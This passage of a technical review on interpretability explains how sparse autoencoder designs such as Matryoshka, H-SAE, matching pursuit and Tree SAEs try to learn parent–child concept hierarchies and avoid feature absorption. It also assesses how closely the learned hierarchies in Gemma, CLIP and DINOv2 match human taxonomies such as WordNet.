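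$$L(x) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \Bigl\lVert x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant offset. The last term is a standard addition that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

The elephant from the previous section, whose activation is $a + e$ ("animal" plus whatever distinguishes elephants), shows the effect of summing the error over nested dictionary sizes. Take a dictionary of two latents, with "animal" first, and let the sizes be 1 and 2. If "animal" stays active on elephants and the second latent supplies $e$, then "animal" alone leaves an error of $\lVert e\rVert^2 = 1$. If a merged latent has absorbed the elephants, "animal" is inactive on them, and the error with the first latent alone is $\lVert a+e\rVert^2 = 2$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the elephant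 perfectly when they use both latents, so an ordinary SAE's reconstruction loss is the same for each. The nested loss also includes the error from the first latent alone, so absorption adds 1 to the loss for every elephant. This outweighs the benefit of using one fewer active latent unless the pressure for sparsity is strong.

This protection works only if one of the chosen sizes falls between the parent and the child in the ordering. The first nested part of the dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained for Gemma-2-2B contains 2,048 latents. If "animal" and "elephant" are both among them, every term of the sum includes both, and the loss gives no more protection than an ordinary one. In a variant, the researchers drew the sizes at random for each batch so that a boundary could fall anywhere, but this did slightly worse on their benchmarks.

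The other difficulty is hedging, because the first latent in the example also has to serve as a one-latent dictionary. With the frequencies used earlier (30% ordinary animals, 10% elephants), the best single latent points along $a + 0.30\,e$. Minimising the summed error of both dictionary sizes makes the first latent point roughly along $a + 0.16\,e$. So nesting about halves the tilt toward elephants in this case but doesn't remove it.

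A Matryoshka SAE makes hierarchy in the activation sense possible by letting a parent latent stay active alongside its children. It builds in only an order from general to specific and doesn't record which latent is the parent of which, so anyone who wants a tree has to look for the links afterwards.

### The other Matryoshka

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design with the same name for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It nests sparsity levels rather than dictionary sizes. The encoder keeps only the strongest latent, then the strongest two, four, eight and so on, and the loss sums the reconstruction errors over these levels. The selected sets are nested, but the latents in the innermost set vary with the input.

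The paper expects the small sets to capture coarse concepts and the larger ones to add detail. In the elephant case, the incentive runs the other way. These are the squared errors for one elephant:

| What has to rebuild the elephant | "Animal" stays active | Merged latent takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Nested sizes: first latent alone | 1 | 2 |
| Nested sizes: both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Nested sparsity: strongest latent alone | 1 | 0 |
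| Nested sparsity: two strongest latents | 0 | 0 |

When only one latent can be used to rebuild an elephant, a merged elephant latent does it best, so nested sparsity levels favour absorption here even without a sparsity penalty. The design may well have merits, but results for one kind of Matryoshka SAE don't necessarily apply to the other. From here on, "Matryoshka" means nested sizes.

### What nesting achieves

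Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on synthetic activations built from known concepts. They arranged the concepts in a tree, each with its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and a child could be present only if its parent was. An ordinary SAE with the right number of latents learned parent latents that stopped activating whenever one of their children was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents stayed active, and each latent's direction closely matched that of one true concept.

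The next test used a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but it also had a latent for female names that was active on both.

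On Gemma-2-2B, they trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with five nested sizes. The comparison is with an ordinary dictionary of the same size (a Top-K variant that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch), with about 40 latents active per token in both:

| Measure | Matryoshka | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
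| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell by a large amount, while reconstruction worsened by two percentage points. Training also took about 50% longer. When the researchers gave more weight to the larger sizes in the sum, the language model's predictions from the rebuilt activations improved but absorption got worse. On small models trained only on board games, where the true concepts are known from the rules, the Matryoshka SAE did no better than its rivals, and with many active latents it did slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that those models' activations are too small for dictionaries with so many active latents.

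None of these figures measures whether the dictionary contains correct parent–child pairs. The paper comes with an online tool that draws trees, but the tool links latents across separately trained ordinary dictionaries of increasing size. For each candidate pair, it measures how similar the two latents' activations are on the tokens where the narrower latent is active. It then multiplies that similarity by the ratio of the latents' peak strengths and draws a link if the result is above 0.6. If a latent has several qualifying parents, the tool keeps only the best match. The trees are therefore tidy partly because of how they are drawn, and Bussmann and colleagues say that they shouldn't be taken as a full picture of the model.

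A second training run might also produce different general latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that the latents of Matryoshka SAEs are still often redundant and vary between runs. To address this, they train a Matryoshka SAE, select the general latents that account for 90% of the measured influence on the language model's predictions, and train again from scratch with those latents' encoder directions frozen. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. Because each round inherited the frozen directions from the one before, this shows that the 197 latents remained useful, but a run without those frozen directions might still find others.

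### A small dictionary inside each latent

The two-level design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, called the H-SAE, builds the links into the dictionary. It has a top-level dictionary of general latents, and each of these has a small dictionary of its own, with 16 or 64 "sublatents". The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Bigl( z_j\,d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\text{SAE}_j\bigl(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\bigr) \Bigr).$$

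For each of the $k$ strongest general latents (32 in the main experiments), the first term adds its direction $d_j$ with strength $z_j$. The second term projects the activation down to four or eight dimensions, picks the one sublatent that fits best there, and projects the result back up. This is a mixture of experts, because each input uses only a few of the small dictionaries.

The design follows the theory of Park and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the design. It represents a dog breed as the "dog" vector plus a refinement that lies in a small space of its own, so it is hierarchical in the vector sense. It is also automatically hierarchical in the activation sense, because a sublatent can contribute only when its parent is active. If "elephant" is a sublatent of "animal", it can't absorb "animal". A different top-level latent could still absorb the elephants, so the design discourages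 this with a milder version of the nested loss, which adds the error left by the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1.

The researchers trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. With 64 sublatents per parent, the H-SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE that needed four times the computation. It also showed less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary widened.

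The researchers also checked for duplicate latents, such as separate ones for English and French full stops. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents at the last token. English and French passages shared about 3.8 of the eight with the H-SAE and 3.1 with an ordinary SAE. French and Spanish passages shared 5.1 with the H-SAE and 4.4 with the ordinary SAE. The improvement is modest, but it appears in all six language pairs.

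The paper offers only examples as evidence for the hierarchy itself. One top-level latent responds to question words and has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who", which form a good taxonomy because each is a kind of question word. Another responds to marriage, with sublatents for marriage, engagement and divorce. These are related, but a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. A latent for airports has one sublatent for American airports, one for the word "airport" and one for airport size. The paper also mentions a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area with a sublatent for Stanford, which is part of the Bay Area.

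The examples from Gemma's activations include only cases where the sublatent was strongly active. When the researchers trained H-SAEs on the model's unembedding vectors, most sublatents contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. For the word "Queen", one version activated a top-level latent for kings at a strength of 0.53, but the sublatent chosen beneath it, which responds to crowns, was at about −0.001. (The encoder allows slightly negative values.)

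### One latent at a time

In an ordinary SAE, the encoder computes all the strengths at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing:

1. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Repeat with whatever is left over.

The remainder after each step is exactly orthogonal to the direction just used, so the next latent chosen tends to be roughly orthogonal to that direction, even if many latents in the dictionary point in similar directions. Costa and colleagues wanted this because they read Park and colleagues' theorem as requiring concepts on different levels to be orthogonal, while allowing siblings to overlap. Their design is thus meant to capture the vector sense. A child latent in it has to represent the refinement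 $e$ rather than the whole elephant, $a + e$, which isn't orthogonal to $a$.

However, matching pursuit does not by itself prevent absorption. Suppose the dictionary contains "animal" and a merged elephant latent along $(a+e)/\sqrt2$. The merged latent's dot product with an elephant input is $\sqrt2$ and that of "animal" is 1, so the method picks the merged latent. This leaves no residual, so "animal" does not activate. Whether training produces such a merged latent depends on how strongly it rewards finishing in few steps.

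Costa and colleagues tested the method on a tree of 20 concepts adapted from the one Bussmann and colleagues used. Eleven of the concepts are parents, and three of those have three children each. Unlike Bussmann and colleagues, they varied how similar the siblings were, from a correlation of 0 to 0.9.

| | Parents separate from children | Similarity between siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | lost (absorption) | largely kept |
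| Matryoshka SAE | kept in the successful runs | lost |
| Matching pursuit, correlation 0 to 0.3 | kept | kept |
| Matching pursuit, correlation 0.9 | kept | lost |

The Matryoshka SAE made siblings negatively correlated when they should have been unrelated. Hedging would explain this. If an early "animal" latent includes a little of elephant, tiger and toad, it adds all three to every animal, and the elephant latent then has to subtract some tiger and toad. The negative correlation distorts comparisons such as whether a model places elephants nearer to tigers than to toads, and the absorption rate doesn't detect it.

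The comparison wasn't quite even. The other SAEs had to meet a target of 1.36 active latents per input, whereas matching pursuit had no target and ran until almost nothing was left to explain, so merging concepts gave it no advantage. In a later test on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, matching pursuit had a limited number of steps and showed more splitting and absorption than an ordinary Top-K SAE, as we would expect from the elephant example.

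On four image models, matching pursuit explained more of the activations than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. In image–text models such as CLIP, it also found latents that respond to both pictures and their captions, whereas ordinary SAEs mostly learn separate latents for each. Costa and colleagues didn't extract or judge any parent–child pairs from these models. They present the method as a way to study hierarchical structure and say they aren't claiming it is a better SAE overall.

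### A forest of dictionaries

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, suggest that the way a latent splits might itself reveal the model's hierarchy. They therefore train four dictionaries together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and assign latents in each larger dictionary to parents in the next smaller one.

Two devices tie a parent to its children. One is an extra loss on the difference between the parent's contribution and the sum of its children's:

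$$\Bigl\lVert f_p\,d_p - \sum_{c} f_c\,d_c \Bigr\rVert^2.$$

The other is random swapping, which replaces a parent's contribution to the reconstruction with that of its children 5% of the time, so the two should become interchangeable. Every 5,000 training steps, each latent moves to the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the poorest matches get no parent, so the result is a forest rather than a single tree.

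In the forest, a child latent represents a complete concept, and its parent represents a coarser version of it. The elephant latent supplies something like $a + e$, whereas in the H-SAE it supplies only $e$. On an elephant, the extra loss is $\lVert a - (a+e)\rVert^2 = 1$ when "animal" is active and 2 when it is inactive. This encourages the activation sense of hierarchy but, unlike the H-SAE's gate, doesn't guarantee it. The effect is also weak, since the extra loss has a weight of only 0.01.

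One of the trees that Luo and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B looks right almost all the way down:

- references to time
  - the daily timescale
    - "today" and "tonight"
    - the word "day"
    - parts of the day, such as morning and afternoon
  - longer timescales
    - adverbs of time
    - units such as the week

Most people would probably accept the division into days and longer periods. The bottom level is less like a taxonomy, because it sorts partly by meaning and partly by word form. People also wrote the labels by looking at the strongest examples, and Luo and colleagues warn that these labels oversimplify.

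The researchers measured how often a parent is active when its child is. They compared the forest with four separately trained dictionaries, linked afterwards by the same similarity rule.

| Model and layer | Forest | Linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 |

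Training the dictionaries together helps every time, but about a quarter of the child activations in Gemma, and about two thirds in Qwen3-4B, still occur without the parent. The improvement carries over to Qwen, and Luo and colleagues present this as a sign that the method works on other models. But a parent that is inactive for most of its child's activations is hardly a parent in the activation sense. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the misalignment comes from the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

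Absorption fell as a side effect. The largest dictionary scored 0.078, compared with 0.156 for the ordinary one, while the smallest scored about the same as its counterpart. The paper's table reports one minus these scores, so higher is better there. Reconstruction hardly changed. The absorption scores aren't comparable with the 0.05 and 0.49 that Bussmann and colleagues report, which come from larger dictionaries and a different benchmark run.

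Luo and colleagues also used a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, to judge 5,000 parent–child pairs. They gave it about 15 passages for each latent, with the activating words marked, and asked whether one latent's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the other's. The answer was yes more often for the forest than for the dictionaries linked afterwards. This test comes closer to the meaning of "is a kind of" than any statistic based on activations. But the prompt didn't specify which latent was the parent, so a pair could still count as correct if the forest had reversed parent and child.

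### Why coverage doesn't make a parent

The statistic in the last table assumes that a child should be active only when its parent is. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) call this condition activation coverage. They accept it as necessary but show that it isn't sufficient. They found two ways the condition fails in dictionaries of about 24,000 latents for GPT-2 small.

The first is a real counterpart to the always-active latent imagined in the first section. One latent was active on 20% of the tokens tested and perfectly covered most of the interpretable latents, but the researchers could find no meaning for it.

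The second is harder to spot. Latent 1343 responds to time, with words such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Coverage gives it these three children, among others:

- latent 7487, for Monday
- latent 12625, for another special case of time
- latent 15275, for "Republican" and "Democrat"

The "time" latent is active on the political words, but only weakly. Coverage counts any activation above zero, so the third child scores as high as the other two. Cao and colleagues found similar false children in other kinds of dictionary, including one with a coverage of 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE.

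They therefore add a second condition, which concerns directions. They train a linear classifier to recognise the tokens on which the child is active and treat its direction, $d_c^*$, as the child's true concept. Both the parent's direction $d_p$ and the child's direction $d_c$ then have to point partly along it:

$$S = \min\bigl(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\bigr).$$

In the elephant example, the true concept is $(a+e)/\sqrt2$, the parent is $a$ and the child is $e$. The true concept's dot products with the parent and the child are both about 0.71, so the pair scores high. The direction for "time" contributes almost nothing to "Republican", so that pair scores low. In effect, a pair must satisfy the vector sense of hierarchy as well as the activation sense to score high.

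The new condition isn't enough by itself either. Another latent, which responds to number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", matched the classifier for Monday even better than the "time" latent did. Monday isn't a kind of prefix, so the pair should be rejected, but only coverage rules it out.

The Tree SAE enforces both conditions during training. Its latents are arranged in two or four levels, and each latent above the first level can have a parent on any lower-numbered level. A gate sets a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive, as in the H-SAE, and the loss sums the reconstruction error level by level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. The method also moves children that have stopped activating to parents whose inputs are poorly reconstructed. Halfway through training, it removes the link between any child that is still inactive and its parent.

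In Cao and colleagues' tests, the Tree SAE had about as little absorption and splitting as a Matryoshka SAE and reconstructed activations better. It also had more dead latents, which the researchers attribute to the rigid gates. Latents with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to respond to different cases.

To compare hierarchies, the researchers sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and trained a classifier for each of their children. They counted a pair as correct if the parent's and child's directions were both among the five in the whole dictionary that best matched the classifier. The Tree SAE had a much larger share of correct pairs than the Matryoshka, matching pursuit and Top-K SAEs, both for the links it had learned and for links found afterwards by coverage.

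This test is stricter than coverage, and the wrong pairs above show why that matters. But the Tree SAE's loss was designed to satisfy the same condition, which gave it an advantage over designs with other aims. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of its learned links still fail the test. A pair can also pass without being taxonomic. For example, a "tennis" latent and a "tennis racket" latent could meet both conditions, since the racket appears in tennis contexts and its activation would contain much of the tennis direction.

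## How closely do learned hierarchies match human taxonomies?

A parent latent and its children can pass most of the tests in the previous section without resembling any categories a person would recognise. Few researchers have compared learned hierarchies directly with human ones, which is necessary to find out whether they match. Individual latents sometimes match a WordNet group exactly, but the links between WordNet groups appear between latents much less often. The match looks better when the comparison starts from the learned dictionary than when it starts from the human taxonomy.

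### Latents that cover a WordNet group

Olson and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained a separate SAE on ImageNet pictures for each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, an image model from Meta that learns from unlabelled pictures. Each SAE's input was the model's class token, a vector that summarises the whole picture.

For each latent, the researchers listed the ImageNet classes on which it was active. They then found the classes' lowest common hypernym, the most specific WordNet synset that lies above all of them, and calculated two numbers. The *height* is the average number of links from the classes up to that synset, so a greater height means a more general concept. The *coverage* is

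$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes on which the latent is active}}{\text{all ImageNet classes under the lowest common hypernym}}.$$

For example, a latent might be active on grey whales and orcas. Their lowest common hypernym is "whale", and ImageNet has no other whales, so the coverage is 2/2 = 1. In WordNet, the grey whale is two links below "whale" and the orca is three, so the height is 2.5.

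Coverage can understate the match because one outlying class lowers it sharply. If the same latent were also active on one kind of chair, the lowest common hypernym would be near the top of WordNet, above almost every class, and coverage would fall to about 3/1,000. Coverage can also overstate the match when a latent is active on only one class, because the score is then always 1. Olson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and therefore interpret the two numbers together.

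At layer 24, most latents were active either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. An exception was active on seven species of bird, with a coverage of 0.119. Their lowest common hypernym therefore contains about 59 classes (7/0.119), so it must be "bird", which has 59 classes in ImageNet. The latent missed the other 52. It could be a "bird" latent with large gaps, or it could represent something that these seven species share. If so, WordNet has no synset for what they share, because any narrower synset containing all seven would have been the lowest common hypernym.

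The matches are much better at layer 36, where 90 latents were active on more than one class and had a coverage of 1. Their groups include whales, warships, woodwind instruments and elasmobranchs (sharks and rays). The elasmobranch group has five classes in ImageNet but no everyday English name. Heat maps show that the whale latent depends on the animals' bodies, not just on open sea.

The paper describes the early layers as best aligned with ImageNet in its discussion, but the later layers in its results. The results must be right, because the class token holds almost no information about the picture in the early layers. Classifiers trained on it there fail, and an SAE can reconstruct it with very few active latents.

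### How many matches would chance produce?

The 90 latents are 0.7% of a dictionary of 12,288. Many WordNet groups contain only two or three ImageNet classes, so some latents could match a group by chance.

The 90 matches are clearly not the result of random grouping. In a strict tree, two different groups of exactly two classes can't share a class, so 1,000 classes allow at most 500 such groups. There are 499,500 possible pairs of classes, so a random pair has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a group. Even if every latent in the dictionary were active on a random pair, we would expect at most about 12 matches. With random triples, we would expect about 0.02.

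But random grouping is a weak control, because a latent that responds to a visible shape or texture will be active on classes that look alike, and these are often neighbours in WordNet. A better control would include lookalikes that WordNet separates, such as ImageNet's eel and sea snake. If latents group such pairs as readily as they group grey whales with orcas, the dictionary groups classes by appearance and matches WordNet only where lookalikes are also neighbours there. Olson and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also count latents rather than WordNet groups, so we don't know how many groups have a matching latent, or whether several of the 90 latents match the same group.

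Untrained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another useful control. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE latents to labels that people had given to pictures, such as the pattern on a bird's breast or the objects in a street scene. SAEs with random weights also produced matches, and these improved with more latents because there were more chances of an accidental fit. Trained SAEs did much better, but they still recovered the labels less well than classifiers trained directly on the activations.

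The researchers then edited pictures to change one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. Latents from untrained SAEs almost never did. With Top-K SAEs trained on bird pictures, the matches kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A large dictionary can therefore contain latents that fit human labels well on existing pictures without depending on the labelled property. Olson and colleagues' dictionary is six times as large as one with 2,048 latents, and nobody has tested its whale latent on edited pictures.

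### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Comparisons with WordNet work only where WordNet has the right categories. Grandien and colleagues instead drew on research on taxonomies and semantic networks to identify seven requirements that any hierarchy of general and specific concepts should satisfy. For each requirement, they devised a measure that needs no human labels.

| Requirement | In plain words | Measure |
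|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A latent stands for one thing | Average similarity of the images that activate it |
| Abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links on which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | Children of one parent belong together | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
| Activation implication | An active child means an active parent | Share of the child's cases on which the parent is active |
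| Activation dominance | The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of cases with both active in which this is so |
| Frequent refinement | An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's cases with at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | The parent grows stronger with its children | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, when any child is active |

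The first measure is the monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity between pairs of images, with each pair weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent. Suppose a "dog" latent is equally active on two pictures of dogs, which have a similarity of 0.9. Its score is 0.9. If an "animal" latent is equally active on those two pictures and a picture of a snake, whose similarity to each dog is 0.3, its score is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5. The link from "animal" to "dog" passes the abstractness test because the child, "dog", has the higher score.

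Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced this score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* and checked it against people's judgements. They showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set in each pair was more focused on one thing. The answers agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, but only 56% of the time when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1. The abstractness measure counts a link as correct however small the difference in scores, and this includes some links that people could hardly judge.

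In tests by Klotz and colleagues, the average monosemanticity score was almost the same for trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activations. This is a bigger problem for rating a whole dictionary than for comparing a child with its parent, but it is still a reason to check the measure on a hierarchy that people agree about.

Grandien and colleagues applied these measures to ImageNet's own tree, treating membership of a class as an activation of 1. The child was more specific than the parent on 94% of the links, where chance would give 50%, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. So a good human taxonomy does well on these measures. But a tree made by clustering similar pictures would also do well, even if its groups didn't match WordNet's, so a high score doesn't show that a tree matches a human taxonomy. The check covers only the first three requirements, because the other four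 concern how activations vary from image to image, and class membership doesn't vary in that way.

### Mostly two levels

The researchers then compared six SAE designs on the activations that pictures produce in three models: CLIP, DINOv2 and Google's Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. Five of the designs appeared in the previous section. The sixth, EWG-SAE, divides its latents into groups with different sparsity penalties. Each SAE had about 6,100 latents.

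Only the H-SAE, the two-level design, has a built-in tree. For the other designs, Grandien and colleagues linked two latents when one was active in at least 90% of the cases where the other was, giving more weight to cases where the other was strongly active. This method guarantees a high score on activation implication. They then removed small isolated groups and latents with very many children, which tend to be active on everything. The table shows the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

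| Design | Latents in the graph | Parents | Deepest level | Latents at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Top-K | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka (nested sizes) | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | none | none | none | none |

Nearly all of these graphs have only two levels, parents and children. The WordNet chain quoted in the first section has six levels between "canary" and "animal", so in most designs a learned hierarchy could match only a small part of it.

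Nested sparsity is a surprising exception, because the elephant example in the previous section suggested that it would favour absorption. In that example, a single latent had to reconstruct the elephant. Here the smallest level kept 64 latents and the largest kept all of them, so there was room for both "animal" and "elephant", and the denser levels rewarded using both.

However, much of the extra depth may not be taxonomic. The latents become clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but hardly any more specific below that. About 1,700 latents in this graph also overlap heavily with a sibling, meaning that both are active in more than half of the cases where either is. Two near-copies of a "rooster" latent, for example, make the graph larger but don't represent different kinds of bird.

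The H-SAE has the opposite problem. Its gate ensures that a child is never active without its parent, so it satisfies activation implication perfectly. But its abstractness score was close to zero, well below the 50% expected by chance. The parent was almost always more specific than the child, because the parents' images had something in common while a typical child's images were about as varied as random ones. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no recognisable meaning.

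Although a child in the H-SAE represents only a refinement, such as whatever distinguishes elephants from other animals, the images with that refinement should still be pictures of elephants, which are more alike than pictures of animals in general. The result fits the near-zero sublatents that the H-SAE's inventors found for words like "Queen". However, it comes from activations for pictures, and the inventors' main experiments used text, where the children may be better.

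Matching pursuit produced no graph for CLIP or DINOv2. For Gemma-4, it produced only a single parent with its children, in two of three runs. Each step of the method removes what the previous latent explained, so similar latents are unlikely to be active together. When Grandien and colleagues instead linked latents by the similarity of their activations, they obtained a graph of 504 latents for CLIP, but its abstractness score was 0.03. The linking method therefore partly explains the empty graph, but changing it didn't reveal a meaningful hierarchy.

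The designs ranked similarly on all three models, so Grandien and colleagues infer that the shortcomings come mainly from how SAEs are trained rather than from the models. This inference agrees with the earlier evidence on absorption.

### Parents that fade

Ordinary absorption is easy to define because the parent latent is inactive. Grandien and colleagues also measured soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger.

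The elephant example shows how this can happen. Let a picture have the activation $a + s\,e$, where $a$ is what all animals share, $e$ is what distinguishes elephants, and $s$ is how clearly the picture shows an elephant. Suppose that training has stopped halfway to full absorption. The "animal" latent then measures activations along $a - 0.5e$, and its strength is

$$(a - 0.5\,e)\cdot(a + s\,e) = 1 - 0.5\,s.$$

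The elephant latent has strength $s$ and supplies the missing part of $a$, so the reconstruction is still exact. As $s$ rises from 0.4 to 1, the "animal" latent falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the dictionary's evidence for an animal weakens as the elephant becomes clearer. A test that only checks whether "animal" is active would not detect this problem.

In every design that produced a graph, many parents became weaker as their children became stronger, although the average correlation was above zero. The ordinary Top-K SAE scored poorly on both correlation and dominance. The Matryoshka and nested-sparsity designs did better overall but still showed soft absorption. The H-SAE also showed soft absorption; its gate controls whether a child may be active, but not how strong its parent is.

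A negative correlation is better evidence of absorption than a failed dominance test, because a child can be stronger than its parent without any absorption. For example, if the activation of an elephant is $a + 2e$, a perfect dictionary gives "animal" a strength of 1 and "elephant" a strength of 2, and the pair fails the test. Grandien and colleagues note that a model may reasonably have stronger evidence for an egg than for a chicken in a picture of an egg, so they expect the parent to be stronger only on average over a large set of images.

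They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents could be more useful than a sparser one without them. But lower sparsity may have a drawback. In Zhang and colleagues' results for letters, the parents in the densest dictionaries were almost always active with their children but were no longer specific to one letter.

### Angels among the birds

The examples show more about agreement with human categories than the scores do. One tree from the nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP has a latent for birds at the top. Most of its children are kinds of bird, but one is a latent for angels. Below the latent for chickens are latents for roosters, hens and eggs.

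This tree matches neither biological taxonomy nor WordNet, because an egg is not a kind of chicken and an angel is not an animal. But the dictionary contains no names, and "birds" is only a label for the top latent. If that latent responds to feathered wings, angels belong under it and only the label is wrong. It is hard to tell from the images alone whether the latent responds to birds or to feathered wings, because almost everything with feathered wings is a bird.

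In the second tree, a latent for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Appearance can't explain this grouping. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the shared English word. WordNet separates the two senses of "pool", as most speakers would. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so the same type of SAE trained on it would not have the shared word as a basis for grouping billiard tables with water.

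Some trees made no sense under any name. An automatic labelling method called one latent "asheville", after the city in North Carolina, although it responded mainly to birds in flight against an open sky. Its children included latents that responded to pictures of the moon and of plants. Another parent, labelled "moroccan", had children that responded to placeholder graphics. All four trees passed the same rule for drawing links, so latents that are reliably active together may be linked because one is a kind of the other, because one is part of the other, because they share a word, or by accident.

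### Human categories laid over a language model

One way to look for a human taxonomy in a language model is to mark the taxonomy's categories on a map of the model's dictionary. Yan, Liu and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2B in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*. The model has public dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for each of its 26 layers. They used two sets of categories. The first, THINGSplus, has 1,448 everyday concepts that people sorted into 53 categories, such as food and mammals. The second is a hierarchy of academic subjects written with the help of a language model.

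In early layers, the latents for food and electronic devices were mixed, while in later layers they formed separate groups. The boundaries between categories were blurred. One small neighbourhood, where the regions for food and animals met, contained latents for sugar, honey and bees. Academic subjects separated less clearly than everyday things, and a chain of overlapping neighbourhoods led from mathematics to computer science.

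These observations come from pictures, without a score or a comparison with shuffled categories. The matching is also indirect, because the tool selects latents whose descriptions, written by a language model, resemble the concept's name. A search for "fox" kept returning latents about Fox News. Their nearest neighbour was a latent for "wolf", which could mean that the model links the broadcaster to the animal, or that the latent's description is incomplete. Yan and colleagues say their results depend heavily on the quality of these descriptions.

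### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

To avoid relying on descriptions, Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments on first letters appeared earlier, treat a human concept as the set of inputs that fall under it. A latent also defines a set, namely the inputs on which it is active. So does a group of latents, if we count only the inputs on which all of them are active. The question is then how well the two sets agree, and there are three standards:

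- A latent or group *detects* a concept if it is active on every member, whatever else it is active on.
- It *separates* the concept if it is also inactive on every other input in the data.
- It *approximates* the concept if the two sets agree, within a chosen margin of error, over the whole activation space, including regions where there are no data yet.

A latent that is always active detects every concept but doesn't separate any of them from the others. A whale latent with a coverage of 1 comes close to separating whales from ImageNet's other classes. It may still fail to approximate the concept "whale", because the images include only two kinds of whale and can't be used to test how the latent would respond to a sperm whale.

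Zhang and colleagues prove which concepts a group of ReLU latents can separate. Suppose activations are single numbers, with fish at 0, penguins at 1, bats at 2 and sparrows at 3. Each latent is active on one side of some threshold. A latent active above 2.5 separates sparrows from the other animals. Separating penguins takes two latents. If one is active above 0.5 and the other below 1.5, only penguins activate both. But no group of latents can separate "bird", since any range that contains both penguins and sparrows also contains the bats between them.

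In general, such a group exists for a finite set of data only if every non-member lies outside the convex hull of the concept's members, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the members. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so this condition should exclude fewer concepts than it does on a line. The theorem also concerns what suitable latents could do, and training may not produce such latents.

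The best match for a concept is sometimes a group of latents. In a test on ten ImageNet classes with activations from DINOv3 (a newer version of DINOv2), a single ReLU latent identified the tench, a fish, with an F1 of 0.446, while five latents together reached 0.768. Olson and colleagues tested one latent at a time, so they would have missed any WordNet group that only a combination of latents separates.

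### From the taxonomy to the dictionary, and back

Zhang and colleagues then applied this idea to 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They matched each human concept to the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of its members, and called this latent's set of inputs the concept's node.

For letters, the node was close to the human concept in only 5% of cases. More often it contained nearly all the words beginning with the letter but was 2.7 times as large. The node for B, for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox". The extra words tended to have the letter in second place, so the latents seem to represent something like "this letter near the start", which is easy to describe but which people have no word for.

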